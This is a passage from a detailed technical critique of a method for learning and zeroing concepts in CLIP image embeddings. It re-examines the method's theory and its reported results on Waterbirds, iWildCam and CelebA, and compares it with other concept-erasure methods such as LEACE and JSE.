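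Real embeddings contain many species and scenes rather than two on-off concepts, and the variation within each class gives Varimax more information for separating concepts. Among the Waterbirds concepts that Zhao and colleagues display, some describe a species and its markings, others describe the surroundings, and one describes several birds together. This is encouraging, but a concept whose descriptions all mention a forest may still partly encode the birds that usually appear in front of forests. One precaution would be to learn the dictionary from images in which bird and background are uncorrelated, such as the balanced test split, and apply it to the other images. This requires either background labels, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary, or a different collection of photographs.

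There is also evidence within the method that real coefficients are not independent. The rotated coefficients satisfy

$$Z^\top Z=R^\top D^2R$$

If the coefficients were independent with averages of zero, the left side would be almost diagonal for a large collection of images. The right side would then have to be almost diagonal too, which is possible only if $R$ just reorders the axes, flips signs or mixes directions of equal strength. So if the concept vectors were also at right angles, the singular vectors would usually be the concepts already, and Varimax would change almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues find that the rotation makes the concepts much clearer, so at least one of these conditions must not hold.

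Rohe and Zeng's model avoids this problem by placing an extra matrix $B$, which can mix independent concepts, between the coefficients and the dictionary, so that $A$ is on average $ZBY^\top$. Zhao and colleagues left $B$ out so that each coefficient belongs to exactly one concept vector. This makes the dictionary easier to read and zeroing easier to define, but it makes the theorem less relevant to the cases where the rotation is useful.

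### The error of a fixed dictionary

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the reconstruction error of a fixed dictionary. Let $C^*$ be the matrix of true concept vectors and $C_W$ the matrix of fixed ones, such as word embeddings. Suppose that even the best combinations of the fixed vectors miss the true ones by at least $\delta$:

$$\min_P\lVert C_WP-C^*\rVert_F\ge\delta>0$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If the embeddings are exactly $A=Z^*C^{*\top}$, then for any choice of coefficients $Z$

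$$\lVert A-ZC_W^\top\rVert_F\ge\sigma_k(Z^*)\,\delta$$

Here $\sigma_k(Z^*)$ is the smallest singular value of the true coefficients. It is large when every concept contributes substantially to the images and no concept's coefficients can be predicted from the others. With $\delta=0.5$ and $\sigma_k=20$, the total error is at least 10. If an error of 10 is spread evenly over 10,000 images, each embedding has an error of 0.1, compared with its length of 1.

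The bound makes sense for a short dictionary that lacks the right words. For example, a list with no word for eyeglasses or anything like them cannot describe a photograph of someone wearing them. But the bound does not explain SpLiCE's errors. The word dictionary of Bhalla and colleagues is overcomplete, so some combination of its vectors reproduces any true concept exactly, which makes both $\delta$ and the bound zero. SpLiCE's reconstructions are poor because it allows only a few words per image and no negative weights, and the theorem includes neither restriction.

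Zhao and colleagues rebuilt embeddings of the ImageNet validation photographs from different numbers of concepts and plotted their cosine similarity with the originals. The similarity rises with the number of concepts. It is lower for the larger ViT-L/14 model than for ViT-B/32, because the same number of directions must cover 768 dimensions rather than 512. At comparable numbers of concepts, the learned dictionary reproduces the embeddings much more closely than SpLiCE.

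In this comparison, "number of concepts" can mean the size of the vocabulary or the number of concepts used to describe one image. For the learned dictionary, both are 50. SpLiCE has a vocabulary of 15,000 words, and it may describe one image with 20 of them and the next with 20 others. The learned dictionary also has the advantage that singular value decomposition fits its directions to a particular collection of images. If the similarities were measured on the same photographs that Zhao and colleagues used to learn the concepts, they do not show how well the dictionary would describe new ones.

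Since the rotation does not affect the reconstruction, the high fidelity comes entirely from the singular value decomposition, and any other method that keeps the same 50-dimensional subspace would reconstruct equally well. Zhao and colleagues did not compare their dictionary with sparse autoencoders, neural networks that learn a large dictionary and use only a few of its vectors for each input. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of CLIP and three other models.

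### Naming a concept

A learned concept is a vector that has no name at first. Zhao and colleagues name concepts in two ways. One is to sort the images by their coefficient for the concept and look at the top few, such as the top nine. If these all show butterflies on flowers, the concept is probably about butterflies feeding.

The other way is automatic and uses CLIP's text encoder. It takes a pool of text descriptions, embeds them as the rows of a matrix $T$, and computes

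$$L=TY$$

Each entry of $L$ is the dot product of one description with one concept vector, and the descriptions with the highest values for a concept become its name. The distance between CLIP's image and text embeddings matters less here than it does for SpLiCE. If text embeddings differ from image embeddings by a constant shift, the shift adds the same amount to every description's score for a given concept, so the ranking of descriptions stays the same.

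For ImageNet, the pool consisted of ChatGPT's descriptions of the image classes. One rotated concept received four descriptions, all of butterflies feeding, while the singular vector shown beside it received descriptions of a rain barrel, a room divider, the Gulf of Mexico and a monarch butterfly in flight.

Zhao and colleagues picked the butterfly concept by hand to show the method at its best. They chose a second concept at random from the 50, and its top images show screws. Its descriptions mention drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a set of screwdrivers, which all involve long, thin objects but not screws. Users can expect concepts more like the random one, with a recognisable theme but a name that needs some interpretation.

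The pool also limits which names the concepts can get. The method always returns the highest-scoring descriptions, even if none of them fits, so a concept for motion blur would get the name of some object if no description mentioned blur. The method can therefore name a spurious cue correctly only if the pool contains descriptions of that cue.

The arbitrary sign of each concept could also lead a user to zero the wrong concept, although it makes no difference to zeroing itself. If the rotation returns the butterfly axis pointing backwards, the butterfly photographs have the lowest coefficients, and the top nine images show whatever is least like a butterfly. Rohe and Zeng flip each axis so that its longer tail is on the positive side. Zhao and colleagues list no such step, though it would take only one line of code.

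The concepts can also be added and subtracted. Zhao and colleagues took the concept for a group of dogs, subtracted the one for a single dog and added the one for a bird. The result best matched images and descriptions of groups of birds. This is only one example, but it suggests that directions in this space can represent an idea as abstract as "several" separately from the animal.

### Zeroing a learned concept

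Once the user has decided which concepts are spurious, the edit itself is short. Let $S$ be the set of these concepts and $z_j$ the image's coefficient for concept $j$. The rebuilt embedding is

$$\hat x=\sum_{j\notin S}z_j\,C_j$$

The procedure for Waterbirds is as follows:

1. Learn 50 concepts from the image embeddings and name them.
2. Mark the concepts that describe backgrounds.
3. Set their coefficients to zero in every image and rebuild the embeddings from the remaining concepts.
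4. Run zero-shot classification on the rebuilt embeddings with the texts "a landbird" and "a waterbird".

Suppose an image has coefficients of 0.5 for a duck concept, 0.6 for a forest concept and 0.1 for a concept about groups of birds. Setting the forest coefficient to zero leaves the other two unchanged, because each coefficient is a separate dot product. SpLiCE uses words with overlapping meanings, so running its regression again after removing "forest" could shift that word's weight to "trees".

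The edit also discards the residual, so accuracy could improve because of this loss rather than the zeroing. To control for this, Zhao and colleagues also test embeddings rebuilt from all 50 concepts.

Zhao and colleagues do not report how many concepts they zeroed on any dataset. Removing two of 50 would be a precise correction, but removing 30 would leave the classifier with little of the embedding, and a table of results would not show the difference. Without the number or a list of the removed concepts, nobody else can repeat the edit exactly or check whether a bird concept was removed along with the backgrounds.

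They also do not mention whether they undo the scaling when they rebuild the embeddings. Scaling the rows by positive factors is harmless, because it changes only the length of each embedding, which cosine similarity ignores. Scaling the columns multiplies each of an embedding's 512 numbers by its own factor, which changes the embedding's direction. The text embeddings are not scaled this way, so comparing them with scaled images would distort every similarity. The same mismatch could affect the automatic names, which come from dot products between unscaled texts and concepts learned from scaled images.

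Multiplying the rebuilt embedding by $D_c^{1/2}$ undoes the column scaling. Rohe and Zeng describe this correction for their own method but never apply it. After the correction, the concept vectors in CLIP's original space are $D_c^{1/2}C_j$, which are generally no longer at right angles, so the forest vector that zeroing deletes may have a component along the remaining duck vector. On Waterbirds, zero-shot accuracy hardly changes when Zhao and colleagues rebuild the embeddings from all 50 concepts, which suggests that they either undid the scaling or that its factors were nearly equal.

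Code would settle these questions, but neither the preprint record from June 2025 nor the page for the 2026 version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* links to any. The journal abstract and the preprint both report a gain of 22.6 points in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Rohe and Zeng's R package, `vsp`, implements their version of the decomposition. It would be a good starting point for a reimplementation, but the rotation step would have to change because their algorithm rotates $U$ rather than $UD$.

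## Zeroing background, location and eyeglasses on three benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues tested their edit on Waterbirds, iWildCam and CelebA, using a pretrained ViT-B/32 model from open-clip, a public library of CLIP models, and a dictionary of 50 concepts. They classified three vectors for each image: the original embedding, a reconstruction from all 50 concepts, and a reconstruction with the concepts they judged spurious set to zero. The full reconstruction serves as a control, since rebuilding an embedding can itself change the classification.

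### Choosing which concepts to zero

The selection uses text descriptions and needs no labels on individual images, but the user has to know what the spurious cue is. Zhao and colleagues wrote a separate rule for each dataset.

For Waterbirds, they generated descriptions of the form "a [type of bird] with a [type of background] background" and ranked them for each concept. A concept counts as spurious if its top descriptions share a background but name different birds. For example, if the top three describe a sparrow, a gull and a woodpecker, each with a bamboo background, the concept represents bamboo and counts as spurious.

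This rule can mislabel a concept when bird type and background are correlated. Suppose the top three descriptions are of a gull, a pelican and a tern, all in front of the ocean. The rule marks the concept as spurious because the species varies while the background stays the same, but all three are waterbirds, so the concept may represent "waterbird on water". Requiring both landbirds and waterbirds among the top descriptions would avoid this error.

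For iWildCam, they wrote one set of descriptions about animals and another about locations. They computed the cosine similarity of each concept vector with both sets and zeroed the concepts that strongly matched the location descriptions. They used a similar rule for CelebA, with descriptions of hair colour (the label) and eyeglasses (the cue).

A contrast between two sets of texts works best if every concept belongs to one of them. Many concepts in portraits, such as smiles, hats or studio lighting, probably concern neither hair nor glasses. If the rule depends only on which set is closer, it assigns these concepts almost arbitrarily. Requiring a minimum difference in similarity would keep them from being zeroed by accident, but Zhao and colleagues report no cut-off for any of the three rules, so another team could follow the same instructions and zero different concepts.

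### The results

| Dataset and measure | Original embedding | Rebuilt from 50 concepts | Rebuilt after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average accuracy | 84.8% | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 38.1% | 39.0% | 60.7% |
| Waterbirds, gap (points) | 46.7 | 46.5 | 28.9 |
| iWildCam, accuracy | 6.23% | 3.83% | 18.8% |
| iWildCam, F1 (labelled "micro-F1") | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
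| iWildCam, macro-recall | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| CelebA, average accuracy | 81.2% | 78.1% | 82.6% |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 74.2% | 74.9% | 75.1% |
| CelebA, gap (points) | 7.0 | 3.2 | 7.5 |

Accuracy rises on all three datasets after zeroing, but in the table only Waterbirds shows a clear gain of the kind the edit is meant to produce. Zhao and colleagues conclude more broadly that zeroing consistently improves zero-shot classification.

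### Waterbirds: a large gain in the worst group

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rises from 38.1% to 60.7%. The headline figure of "22.6%" is this difference in percentage points; the relative increase is 59%. Rebuilding the embeddings from 50 concepts adds 0.9 points, and zeroing concept coefficients adds the other 21.7. The reported 17.8% reduction in the gap is also in percentage points.

Average accuracy also rises, by 0.7 points from rebuilding and 4.1 from zeroing, so the gap did not narrow through losses in the easy groups. After the edit, the classifier still mislabels about 40% of the images in its worst group, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

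It is less clear which images these figures describe. The 4,795 images that Zhao and colleagues list for Waterbirds match the training split, whereas the sizes they list for iWildCam and CelebA are those of test splits. The accuracies themselves offer a way to check, because an accuracy is a whole number of images divided by the size of the group. Classifying the original embeddings involves no randomness, so 38.1% has to be such a fraction. *ExMap* (2024) and *Mind the GAP* (2024) both give the group sizes, which allow the following accuracies near 38.1%:

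| Group | Training images | Possible accuracies | Test images | Possible accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 38.1% | 2,255 | 38.1% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 38.0% or 38.6% | 2,255 | 38.1% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 37.5% or 39.3% | 642 | 38.0% or 38.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 38.1% | 642 | 38.0% or 38.2% |

Neither of the two small training groups can produce 38.1%, so if the test used the training split, the worst group must have been one of the two large ones. It can't have been landbirds on land, because they make up 73% of the images and would have pulled the average below 55%. The worst group would then have been waterbirds on water, which would mean CLIP recognised waterbirds better in front of a forest than in front of a lake, the opposite of what a misleading background should cause.

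The test split is more plausible. There, 38.1% fits landbirds on water if the average weights the groups by their shares in the training data. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) uses the same weighting, which began with the makers of Waterbirds. Without it, such a low accuracy on 2,255 of 5,794 images would limit the average to 76%. The waterbird groups also fit if the figures were truncated to one decimal instead of rounded, since 245 correct answers out of 642 make 38.16%. The 39.0% for the rebuilt embeddings fits the same groups and no others.

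So Zhao and colleagues probably did not measure the accuracies on 4,795 images. They may still have learned the concepts from that many images, in which case they tested the dictionary on new ones. If they learned the concepts from the test images instead, the table does not show whether the edit works on new photographs.

How to interpret the 4.1-point rise in average accuracy also depends on how the average is weighted. If groups are weighted by their share of the training set, the two with mismatched backgrounds make up only 5% of the average. Both have an accuracy of at least 39.0% before zeroing, so even perfect accuracy on them would raise the average by just over 3 points. At least one point must therefore come from birds on their usual backgrounds. For these birds the background helps identify the class, so deleting it should, if anything, lower accuracy. The edit must then have done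 something besides removing a misleading cue, such as shifting the decision threshold between the two classes. With a plain average over the test split, the mismatched groups make up half the average and could account for the whole rise.

The accuracies of all four groups would settle this. They would also help explain why the starting point differs so much from the 69.1% average and 41.5% worst-group accuracy that Wu and Cai measured for ViT-B/32. The difference could come from the pretrained weights, the class texts or the way the average is weighted.

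### iWildCam: three times the accuracy, no better than guessing

On iWildCam, rebuilding the embeddings lowers accuracy from 6.23% to 3.83%. Zeroing the location concepts then raises it to 18.8%, about triple the original accuracy, as Zhao and colleagues report.

All three figures are low, however. Always answering "empty" would probably do better, because that is the right answer for about 34% of the full benchmark. *The iWildCam 2020 Competition Dataset* (2020) reports that about half of the larger collection behind the benchmark is empty, and that this share varies between locations. It also reports that a few species are very common and many are rare. A classifier can gain a lot of accuracy on such data by giving a common answer more often.

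Macro-recall, the average of the classes' recalls, is harder to raise in this way. A program that gives the same answer every time finds all the photographs of one class and none of the others. If all 182 classes occur in the test set, its macro-recall is

$$\frac{1}{182}\approx 0.0055$$

The edited embeddings reach 0.006, about the same as this program, and they may even do worse. Koh and colleagues assigned whole locations to the test set at random, so some animals may never have passed its 48 cameras. If only 100 classes occur and the average covers only those, a constant answer scores 0.010.

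Suppose 34% of the test photographs are empty and a program guesses without looking at them. If it answers "empty" 18% of the time and otherwise picks one of the 181 animals at random, its accuracy is about 6.4%. If it answers "empty" 55% of the time instead, its accuracy roughly triples to about 18.9%, but its expected macro-recall is 0.0055 in both cases.

The one difference between the actual classifier and this program is that the classifier's macro-recall rose from 0.002 to 0.006 along with its accuracy. But a single class could explain this increase. Summed over 182 classes, the increase is about 0.7, which is what would result if the classifier found 80% of the photographs in one class instead of 10%.

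The two measures together also show what kind of photographs the classifier got right. A macro-recall of 0.006 means that the recalls of all 182 classes sum to about 1.1. Accuracy adds up the same recalls after multiplying each by the class's share of the photographs:

$$\text{accuracy}=\sum_c s_c\,\text{recall}_c$$

For recalls that sum to 1.1 to give 18.8%, the shares $s_c$ must average about 17% when weighted by recall. Few classes can be that common, so most of the correct answers after zeroing must come from one or a few very frequent classes, probably including "empty". The edit probably doesn't help an ecologist who wants to find ocelots.

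The scores before zeroing are stranger, because 0.002 and 0.001 are well below chance. Random answers have an expected macro-recall of 1/182, or about 0.0055, whatever their proportions, as long as every class occurs in the test set. A classifier can score well below chance if most of its answers name classes missing from the test set, or if a programming error has put the class names in a different order from the labels. Zhao and colleagues give their class texts only for Waterbirds, so readers can't tell whether either happened. An improvement over such a poor baseline is weak evidence about location concepts.

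The column labelled "micro-F1" doesn't match the accuracy, though the two should be equal when each photograph has one label and gets one prediction. Micro-F1 pools the errors of all classes before computing precision and recall. Calling a deer a fox counts as one false positive for "fox" and one false negative for "deer", so the pooled counts of each are equal, and precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy. For the original embeddings, micro-F1 would have to be 0.0623, but the table has 0.001.

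The column probably shows macro-F1, the benchmark's usual measure. Zeroing raised the score from 0.1 to 0.3 on the 0-to-100 scale that Koh and colleagues use for their baselines. Their ResNet-50, trained on the task, reached 31.0 on unseen cameras.

### CelebA: a better average and an unchanged worst group

The CelebA test uses the 19,962 images of the official test split. *Mind the GAP* divides them by hair colour and gender into 9,767 non-blond women, 7,535 non-blond men, 2,480 blond women and 180 blond men. Zhao and colleagues divide them by hair colour and eyeglasses instead, so their worst-group accuracy of 75.1% does not measure accuracy on blond men.

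Worst-group accuracy rises by 0.9 points, of which 0.7 come from rebuilding the embeddings and only 0.2 from zeroing. The gain from zeroing amounts to two people in a group of 1,000, which is too small to attribute to the removal of glasses.

Average accuracy changes much more, falling by 3.1 points when the embeddings are reduced to 50 concepts and rising by 4.5 when the glasses concepts are zeroed. Almost all the benefit of zeroing therefore went to groups other than the worst one. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy grew from 3.2 to 7.5 points, slightly more than the 7.0 of the original embeddings. The full reconstruction has the smallest gap only because its average is the lowest. Zeroing does give the highest average and worst-group accuracy of the three, as Zhao and colleagues say, but if glasses had been misleading the classifier, the groups it misclassified because of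 them should have gained most.

It is also possible that glasses never caused the model's errors. A gap of 7 points between the average and the worst group can arise because one hair colour is harder to recognise than the other. One could test this by comparing accuracy with and without glasses, separately for blond people and for people with other hair colours. If the accuracies barely differ, there is no cue to remove. Zhao and colleagues report neither these accuracies nor whether glasses become harder to detect after the edit. Bhalla and colleagues did test detection when they removed glasses from SpLiCE embeddings. They showed that some of the information about glasses was lost, but did not show a benefit for another task. Zhao and colleagues do show a benefit, but it may have nothing to do with glasses.

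Zhao and colleagues also say they achieved the CelebA result with "only 5% of the original embedding dimensions". This does not match the stated setup, in which fifty concepts are 9.8% of 512 dimensions. The first author's dissertation, *Quantifying and Exploiting Latent Structure in Machine Learning* (Zhao, 2025), repeats the sentence and the results without explaining the number.

The five per cent figure may be a mistake, or it may cover only the concepts that remained after zeroing. In the second case, about 26 concepts remained (five per cent of 512), so roughly 24 of the 50 would have been set to zero. That is a lot for a single accessory, but about what one would expect from a rule that sorts every concept into "hair" or "glasses" by whichever set of texts is closer. The edit would then have deleted many concepts unrelated to glasses, which could explain why average accuracy changed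 so much while worst-group accuracy stayed the same. This reading is a guess, because nothing else in the experiment indicates how many concepts were removed.

### Sampling error and repeated runs

The table has no confidence intervals. For the worst group on Waterbirds, a reader can estimate the sampling error from the group's size. An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images has a 95% margin of roughly

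$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 60.7%, the margin of error is 2.0 points for a group of 2,255 images and 3.8 points for a group of 642. The 21.7-point change from zeroing is far larger than either margin, so random selection of test images cannot explain it. The 0.9-point change from rebuilding is well within both margins. A paired comparison would be more precise because both rows use the same images, but it requires knowing how many individual predictions changed.

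The margin of error for CelebA depends on the sizes of the groups with and without glasses, which Zhao and colleagues do not list. Even if the worst group had 2,000 people, the margin at 75% accuracy would be 1.9 points, larger than the total gain of 0.9 points.

iWildCam needs more care. The usual way to get an interval for a measure like macro-F1 is the bootstrap, which draws new test sets from the old one with replacement. *Accuracy on the Line* avoided it for this dataset because many classes are so rare that they vanish entirely from some of the new test sets, which biases the score.

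Sampling error covers only the choice of images. The dictionary can also vary if the Varimax search stops at a different local maximum. One run might separate forests from woodpeckers, and another might leave them in the same concept. Zhao and colleagues used five random seeds to test whether embeddings have preferred directions, but they report no repeated runs of the edit and give its results only with a dictionary of 50 concepts. It is therefore unknown whether 60.7% is typical or comes from an unusually good dictionary.

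The unreported cut-offs add to this uncertainty. Trying several cut-offs and keeping the one with the best test accuracy will overestimate the benefit. There is no evidence that Zhao and colleagues did this. Waterbirds has 1,199 validation images that can be used to choose cut-offs before testing, but they do not mention using them.

### Zeroing concepts at random

The full reconstruction controls for the lost residual, but not for the effect of deleting further concepts regardless of their meaning. If the Waterbirds edit removed 12 background concepts, the natural comparison would be to zero 12 randomly chosen concepts, repeat this a few hundred times, and count how often worst-group accuracy reaches 60.7%. The gain depends on choosing background concepts if random deletions almost never reach that accuracy, but not if they often do.

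Such a result is plausible because every concept with a non-zero coefficient contributes to the class scores. Zhao and colleagues did not centre the embeddings, so many concepts probably have a substantial average coefficient, and deleting one moves the scores of nearly all images in the same direction. This can help when the original classifier favours one class too much. The results on the other two datasets make the possibility worth taking seriously. Accuracy rose on iWildCam with macro-recall no better than guessing, and on CelebA with almost no change in the worst group.

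The random concepts should also contribute about as much to the embeddings in total as the background concepts do. Backgrounds fill much of each photograph, so their coefficients may be larger than average, and zeroing concepts with small coefficients would be too weak a comparison. One could redraw the random sets until the totals are similar. A second control would zero the bird concepts and keep the backgrounds. If the concepts are named correctly, accuracy should then fall towards 50% on a test set where backgrounds are balanced within each class and the two classes count equally.

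## What is lost with a zeroed coefficient

Even zeroing a randomly chosen concept could change accuracy, because it removes more from an embedding than one cue. The losses are easiest to work out when the concept vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, as in the dictionary of Zhao and colleagues.

### Zeroing as a projection

With such an orthonormal dictionary, the coefficient $a_j$ is the dot product $x\cdot C_j$. If $S$ is the set of zeroed concepts, the edited embedding is

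$$\hat x=\sum_{j\notin S}(x\cdot C_j)\,C_j=Px,\qquad P=\sum_{j\notin S}C_jC_j^\top$$

The orthogonal projection matrix $P$ moves each embedding to the nearest point in the space spanned by the remaining concepts. Two images that differ only in the deleted concepts get the same vector, so no later calculation can distinguish them.

With $\bar a_j$ as the average of coefficient $j$ over a dataset, the discarded part is

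$$x-\hat x=r+\sum_{j\in S}\bar a_j\,C_j+\sum_{j\in S}(a_j-\bar a_j)\,C_j$$

The first term is the residual, which the dictionary did not reproduce. The second is the average contribution of the deleted concepts, which is the same for every image. Only the third varies with the deleted concepts from image to image, so only it can distinguish a forest from a lake.

The squared lengths of these parts add up, because the vectors are at right angles:

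$$\lVert x\rVert^2=\lVert\hat x\rVert^2+\sum_{j\in S}a_j^2+\lVert r\rVert^2$$

If an embedding of length 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with its full reconstruction, the residual has a squared length of $1-0.9^2=0.19$. Zeroing coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3 removes another 0.34, leaving 0.47 of the original squared length.

The user can keep the residual by subtracting the unwanted concepts from the original embedding instead of rebuilding it from the remaining concepts. If a dictionary has 50 concepts and the user zeroes 10, rebuilding leaves 40 of CLIP's 512 dimensions, whereas subtraction leaves 502. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) use subtraction in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* to remove knowledge of topics such as Harry Potter from language models. They write each word fragment's vector as a sum of learned features plus an error term, subtract the topic's features, and keep everything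 else.

For bird photographs, the residual might contain plumage details that 50 concepts cannot express, but it might also contain leftover background. Zhao and colleagues test only embeddings without the residual. Leaving it out hardly matters on Waterbirds, since rebuilding embeddings from all 50 concepts changed worst-group accuracy by less than a point.

SpLiCE's word vectors overlap, so setting their coefficients to zero is not an orthogonal projection, and the squared lengths do not add up in this way.

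### Which concepts can change a prediction

The size of a coefficient is a poor guide to its effect on classification. With $w=t_{\text{water}}-t_{\text{land}}$ as the difference between the two class texts, the margin of the original embedding is

$$x\cdot w=\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_j\,(C_j\cdot w)+r\cdot w$$

and the margin after zeroing is

$$\hat x\cdot w=\sum_{j\notin S}a_j\,(C_j\cdot w)$$

CLIP also divides by the length of the embedding, but this does not change the sign of the margin. A concept at right angles to $w$ has $C_j\cdot w=0$ and contributes nothing to any image's margin. Zeroing its coefficient cannot change any prediction, even if that coefficient is the largest in the image. For this to hold with more than two classes, the concept has to be at right angles to the difference between every pair of class text embeddings.

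For example, a studio-lighting concept with a coefficient of 0.6 and $C_j\cdot w=0$ has no effect on the margin, while a forest concept with a coefficient of 0.1 and $C_j\cdot w=-0.3$ lowers it by 0.03, which was enough to misclassify the waterbird in the opening example.

A user can calculate these dot products before editing anything, using only the dictionary and the class texts. On CelebA, they would show whether the eyeglasses concepts could affect the choice between blond and non-blond hair, but Zhao and colleagues do not report them.

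Given the formula, the class texts "a landbird" and "a waterbird" may also be a source of bias, because they contain the words "land" and "water". If the text encoder responds to those words separately, $w$ points partly towards water backgrounds. Class texts that name gulls, ducks and sparrows might then reduce the influence of the background without editing the images.

### Three ways the same edit can turn out

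Let $y$ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let $b$ be +1 for a water background and −1 for land. A positive margin means the prediction is "waterbird". In each of these invented cases, the user zeroes one concept that looks like a background concept.

| Case | Contribution of the zeroed concept | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | $0.4b$ | $0.3y+0.4b$ | $0.3y$ |
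| Entangled | $0.16y+0.4b$ | $0.22y+0.4b$ + noise | $0.06y$ + noise |
| Offset | $0.8+0.4b$ | $0.3y+0.4b$ | $0.3y-0.8$ |

In the clean case, the classifier gets every mismatched bird wrong before zeroing. For example, a waterbird on land has a margin of $0.3-0.4=-0.1$. Zeroing raises that margin to 0.3, and the classifier then gets all four groups right.

In the entangled case, the concept also carries most of the information about the bird. The noise stands for everything else in the picture and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. Before the edit, mismatched birds have an average margin of 0.18 on the wrong side, so the classifier gets only about 4% of them right. It gets almost all matched birds right, so if 95% of the images are matched, its average accuracy is about 95%. After the edit, the average margin is 0.06 on the correct side for every group, which is less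 than the noise's standard deviation. Accuracy is then about 73% in every group and on average.

Whether this edit is an improvement depends on its purpose. Worst-group accuracy rises by 69 points and the gap disappears, but average accuracy falls by 22 points. Someone who looked only at the gap would think the removal was perfect. Zhao and colleagues' edit on Waterbirds raised both worst-group and average accuracy, so any entanglement there was milder than in this example.

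In the offset case, the concept's coefficient averages 1. Suppose it is $1+0.5b$ and $C_j\cdot w=0.8$, so that the concept contributes $0.8+0.4b$ to the margin. The other concepts contribute $0.3y-0.8$, and the two constants cancel. Zeroing the concept removes the 0.8 but leaves the −0.8, so the margins become −0.5 for waterbirds and −1.1 for landbirds, and the classifier labels every bird a landbird. The two kinds are still 0.6 apart, so the information about the birds is intact and only the threshold is wrong.

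### Replacing a coefficient with its average

Mean ablation avoids the offset by setting the coefficient to its average instead of zero:

$$\hat x_{\text{mean}}=\hat x+\sum_{j\in S}\bar a_j\,C_j$$

In the offset case, mean ablation restores the missing 0.8 and leaves a margin of $0.3y$, as in the clean case. The coefficient is still constant across images, so it carries no information about the background. Mean ablation does not help with entanglement, because it removes the same variation as zeroing.

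The average has to come from suitable images, because it is 1 in the example only if water and land backgrounds are equally common. In the Waterbirds training split, about 26% of the backgrounds are water, so the average coefficient would be 0.76 and contribute 0.61 to the margin. The margin would then be about 0.11 for waterbirds and −0.49 for landbirds. Both signs are correct, but a little noise could make the margin negative for many waterbirds.

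With an orthonormal dictionary, subtracting the average embedding before the decomposition makes each coefficient average zero. Setting a coefficient to zero is then the same as mean ablation, as long as the average embedding is added back afterwards. SpLiCE centres its embeddings but doesn't allow negative coefficients, so a word that appears in some images and has a coefficient of zero in the rest still has an average above zero. Removing that word can leave a small offset.

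Zhao and colleagues list no centring step. Without one, the Varimax rotation can spread the average embedding over many of the 50 concepts, so some of the zeroed background concepts may have added a constant to every margin.

Repeating the Waterbirds edit with mean ablation would show how much this matters. The margins from the two edits differ by the same constant for every image:

$$\hat x_{\text{mean}}\cdot w-\hat x\cdot w=\sum_{j\in S}\bar a_j\,(C_j\cdot w)$$

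Controlling for the threshold would show whether the 21.7-point gain from zeroing comes from deleting the variation in the background or from moving the threshold, which a user could do without a concept dictionary.

### How correlated data mixes the bird with its background

Entanglement is likely whenever a method learns its directions from data in which bird and background are correlated. One simple way to find a background direction is to subtract the average embedding of images on land from the average of images on water. In the Waterbirds training split, 1,057 of the 1,241 birds on water are waterbirds, or 85%. On land, it is 56 of 3,554, or 1.6%. If bird and background contribute separately to an embedding, then

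$$\text{water average}-\text{land average}=\Delta_{\text{background}}+0.84\,\Delta_{\text{bird}}$$

So the supposed background direction contains 84% of the average difference between waterbirds and landbirds. The second term would be zero in a dataset with balanced backgrounds.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, measured the damage from such mixing. They compared their own method, joint subspace estimation (JSE), with four existing ones. One of these, adversarial removal, left the background features in the embeddings. The other three and JSE learn from embeddings with labels for the background and then project out part of the space:

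| Method | What it removes |
|---|---|
| INLP (iterative null-space projection) | The direction a linear classifier uses to predict the background; it then repeats this on what is left until a new classifier does no better than guessing |
| RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) | A subspace found by training a projection until a linear classifier cannot predict the background |
| LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) | The part that has to go so that no linear classifier can predict the background; it has a direct formula |
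| JSE | Directions that predict the background better than the bird and are at right angles to the bird directions |

They made several versions of Waterbirds, each with 4,775 training images. The share of images in which the bird matched its background ranged from 50% to 90% across versions. For each version, they fine-tuned a ResNet50 and reduced its last-layer embeddings from 2,048 to 300 dimensions. After removing the background directions, they trained a new linear classifier to recognise the birds. In the test set of 5,796 images, the background was unrelated to the type of bird. The table shows the accuracies when the bird matched its background in 90% of the training images, averaged over five runs.

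| Group | No removal | INLP | RLACE | LEACE | JSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 98.4% | 71.8% | 57.4% | 61.1% | 91.9% |
| Landbird on water | 77.5% | 89.8% | 92.9% | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.7% | 96.1% | 95.4% | 89.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 92.0% | 79.7% | 75.5% | 78.6% | 88.8% |
| Worst group | 72.4% | 71.8% | 57.4% | 61.1% | 87.8% |
| Average | 86.7% | 82.0% | 77.5% | 78.5% | 90.4% |

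The worst group can change from run to run, so worst-group accuracy is sometimes slightly below the lowest group average. INLP, RLACE and LEACE all lowered both worst-group and average accuracy at this match rate. The damage depends on the correlation. At a 50% match rate, all the methods had a worst-group accuracy between 87% and 88%, the same as without removal. At 60%, INLP, RLACE and LEACE improved on the unedited classifier by 1 to 3 points, but by 80% all three were worse than it.

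These accuracies are not comparable with the 60.7% that Zhao and colleagues reached on Waterbirds. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the task, trained a classifier and used background labels, whereas zero-shot CLIP involves none of these steps.

### Why the matched birds suffer

After INLP, RLACE or LEACE removes the background concept, the classifier does worst on birds shown on their matching background, which used to be the easy ones. With LEACE, it gets 91.1% of landbirds right on water but only 61.1% on land, and it is also more accurate for waterbirds on land than on water. The classifier now seems to treat water as evidence for a landbird.

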